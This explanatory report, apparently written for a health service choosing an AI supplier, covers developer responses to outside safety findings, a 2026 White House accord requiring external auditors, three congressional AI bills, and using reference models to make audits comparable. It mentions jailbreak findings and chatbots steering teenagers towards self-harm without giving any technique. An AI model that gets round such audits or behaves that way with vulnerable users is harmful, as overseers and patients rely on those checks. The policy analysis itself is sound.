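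Companies could have acted on much more than 14% of the serious warnings, because the researchers' definition of a response excludes some fixes. FAR.AI, for instance, gave developers a private report on the jailbreaks it had found. If Google blocked all of them in its next model without mentioning FAR.AI, this would not count as a response. The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored the other 86%, but it does support the narrower complaint that outsiders usually can't find out whether a company fixed the problem.

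To compare companies more fairly, a buyer should follow the same few findings at each one rather than rank companies by how many findings they have left unanswered. Evaluators publish more about companies that cooperate or have popular models, so those companies tend to collect more findings of every kind. The health service could choose five published weaknesses that outsiders had found in all three bidders' products, then ask each bidder what it changed, when, and who retested the product afterwards. This would also give bidders a chance to prove repairs they had not announced.

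AI evaluators can usually publish warnings, but they cannot require developers to respond. Belfer Center researchers compared these evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules on access, company responses, repairs and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently.

### External auditors by 31 December

In September 2026, six companies signed a safety accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In early December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

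| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

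The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. By New Year, all six companies could truthfully tell the health service that they have an external auditor, even though one might have hired a large team with access to unreleased models and another might have signed a contract for a short review of its paperwork.

The accord is also an American agreement that many possible suppliers, including Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never joined. If one of them bids, its lack of an auditor under the accord is not evidence that its product is less safe.

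### Three bills before Congress

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
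| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make results comparable, because one government body would test every company's models against common standards. It would also require tests before a company used a model internally, a stage outsiders currently see little of. The sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Even if it passed soon, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

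The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, sorted developers into tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about that version, sets them out:

- Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework and an independent audit every year.
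- A "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to keep a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. About five companies would qualify.

Developers could redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets or security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so two companies' reports could have gaps in different places. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

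Supporters of private verifiers object to having the government do the testing. An opinion article on an earlier draft, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that simply funding CAISI to run the tests won't work, because "the tests don't exist yet". Competing verifiers might invent better ones. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* makes the related point that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A test fixed in law could therefore be out of date before the first audit.

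OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. Its support helps the political case for audits, but a buyer can't judge from it how OpenAI's products would do in one.

The bills focus on catastrophic risks, but the health service worries mainly about more ordinary ones. The Washington Examiner article describes a separate, voluntary system that some states are building for dangers such as chatbots steering teenagers towards self-harm. A company could therefore pass every audit Congress required without anyone checking how its assistant responds to a suicidal patient.

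### Several auditors and no common standard

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms. Investors can compare the profits of two companies with different auditors because both companies follow the same accounting rules. AI developers have no equivalent rules. If each of the six accord companies hires its own auditor, and each auditor chooses its own requests, number of attempts and definition of harm, buyers will find the audits as hard to compare as system cards are now.

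The audits would still improve on self-reports, because an auditor with inside access could confirm that a company ran the tests it described and didn't leave out the bad results. The health service could then trust each bidder's figures more, though it couldn't compare one bidder's figures directly with another's.

An outside body sends identical samples to many hospital laboratories so that each can find out whether its results are consistently too high or too low. AI auditors could do the same by testing a shared reference model along with their client's. Suppose Auditor One finds that Bidder A's model fails on 4% of requests, and Auditor Two finds that Bidder B's fails on 2%. If the reference model fails on 8% of Auditor One's requests and 1% of Auditor Two's, then A's model fails half as often as the reference model and B's fails twice as often. B's lower figure probably came from an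 easier test.

One reference model wouldn't be enough, because an auditor's attacks might work unusually well on it. Several models of different strengths would give a better idea of how hard each audit was. The auditors would also need equal access to their clients' systems. If Auditor One tested with the filters off and Auditor Two tested the finished product, results from the reference models would show a difference between the auditors' requests but not the advantage the filters gave Bidder B.
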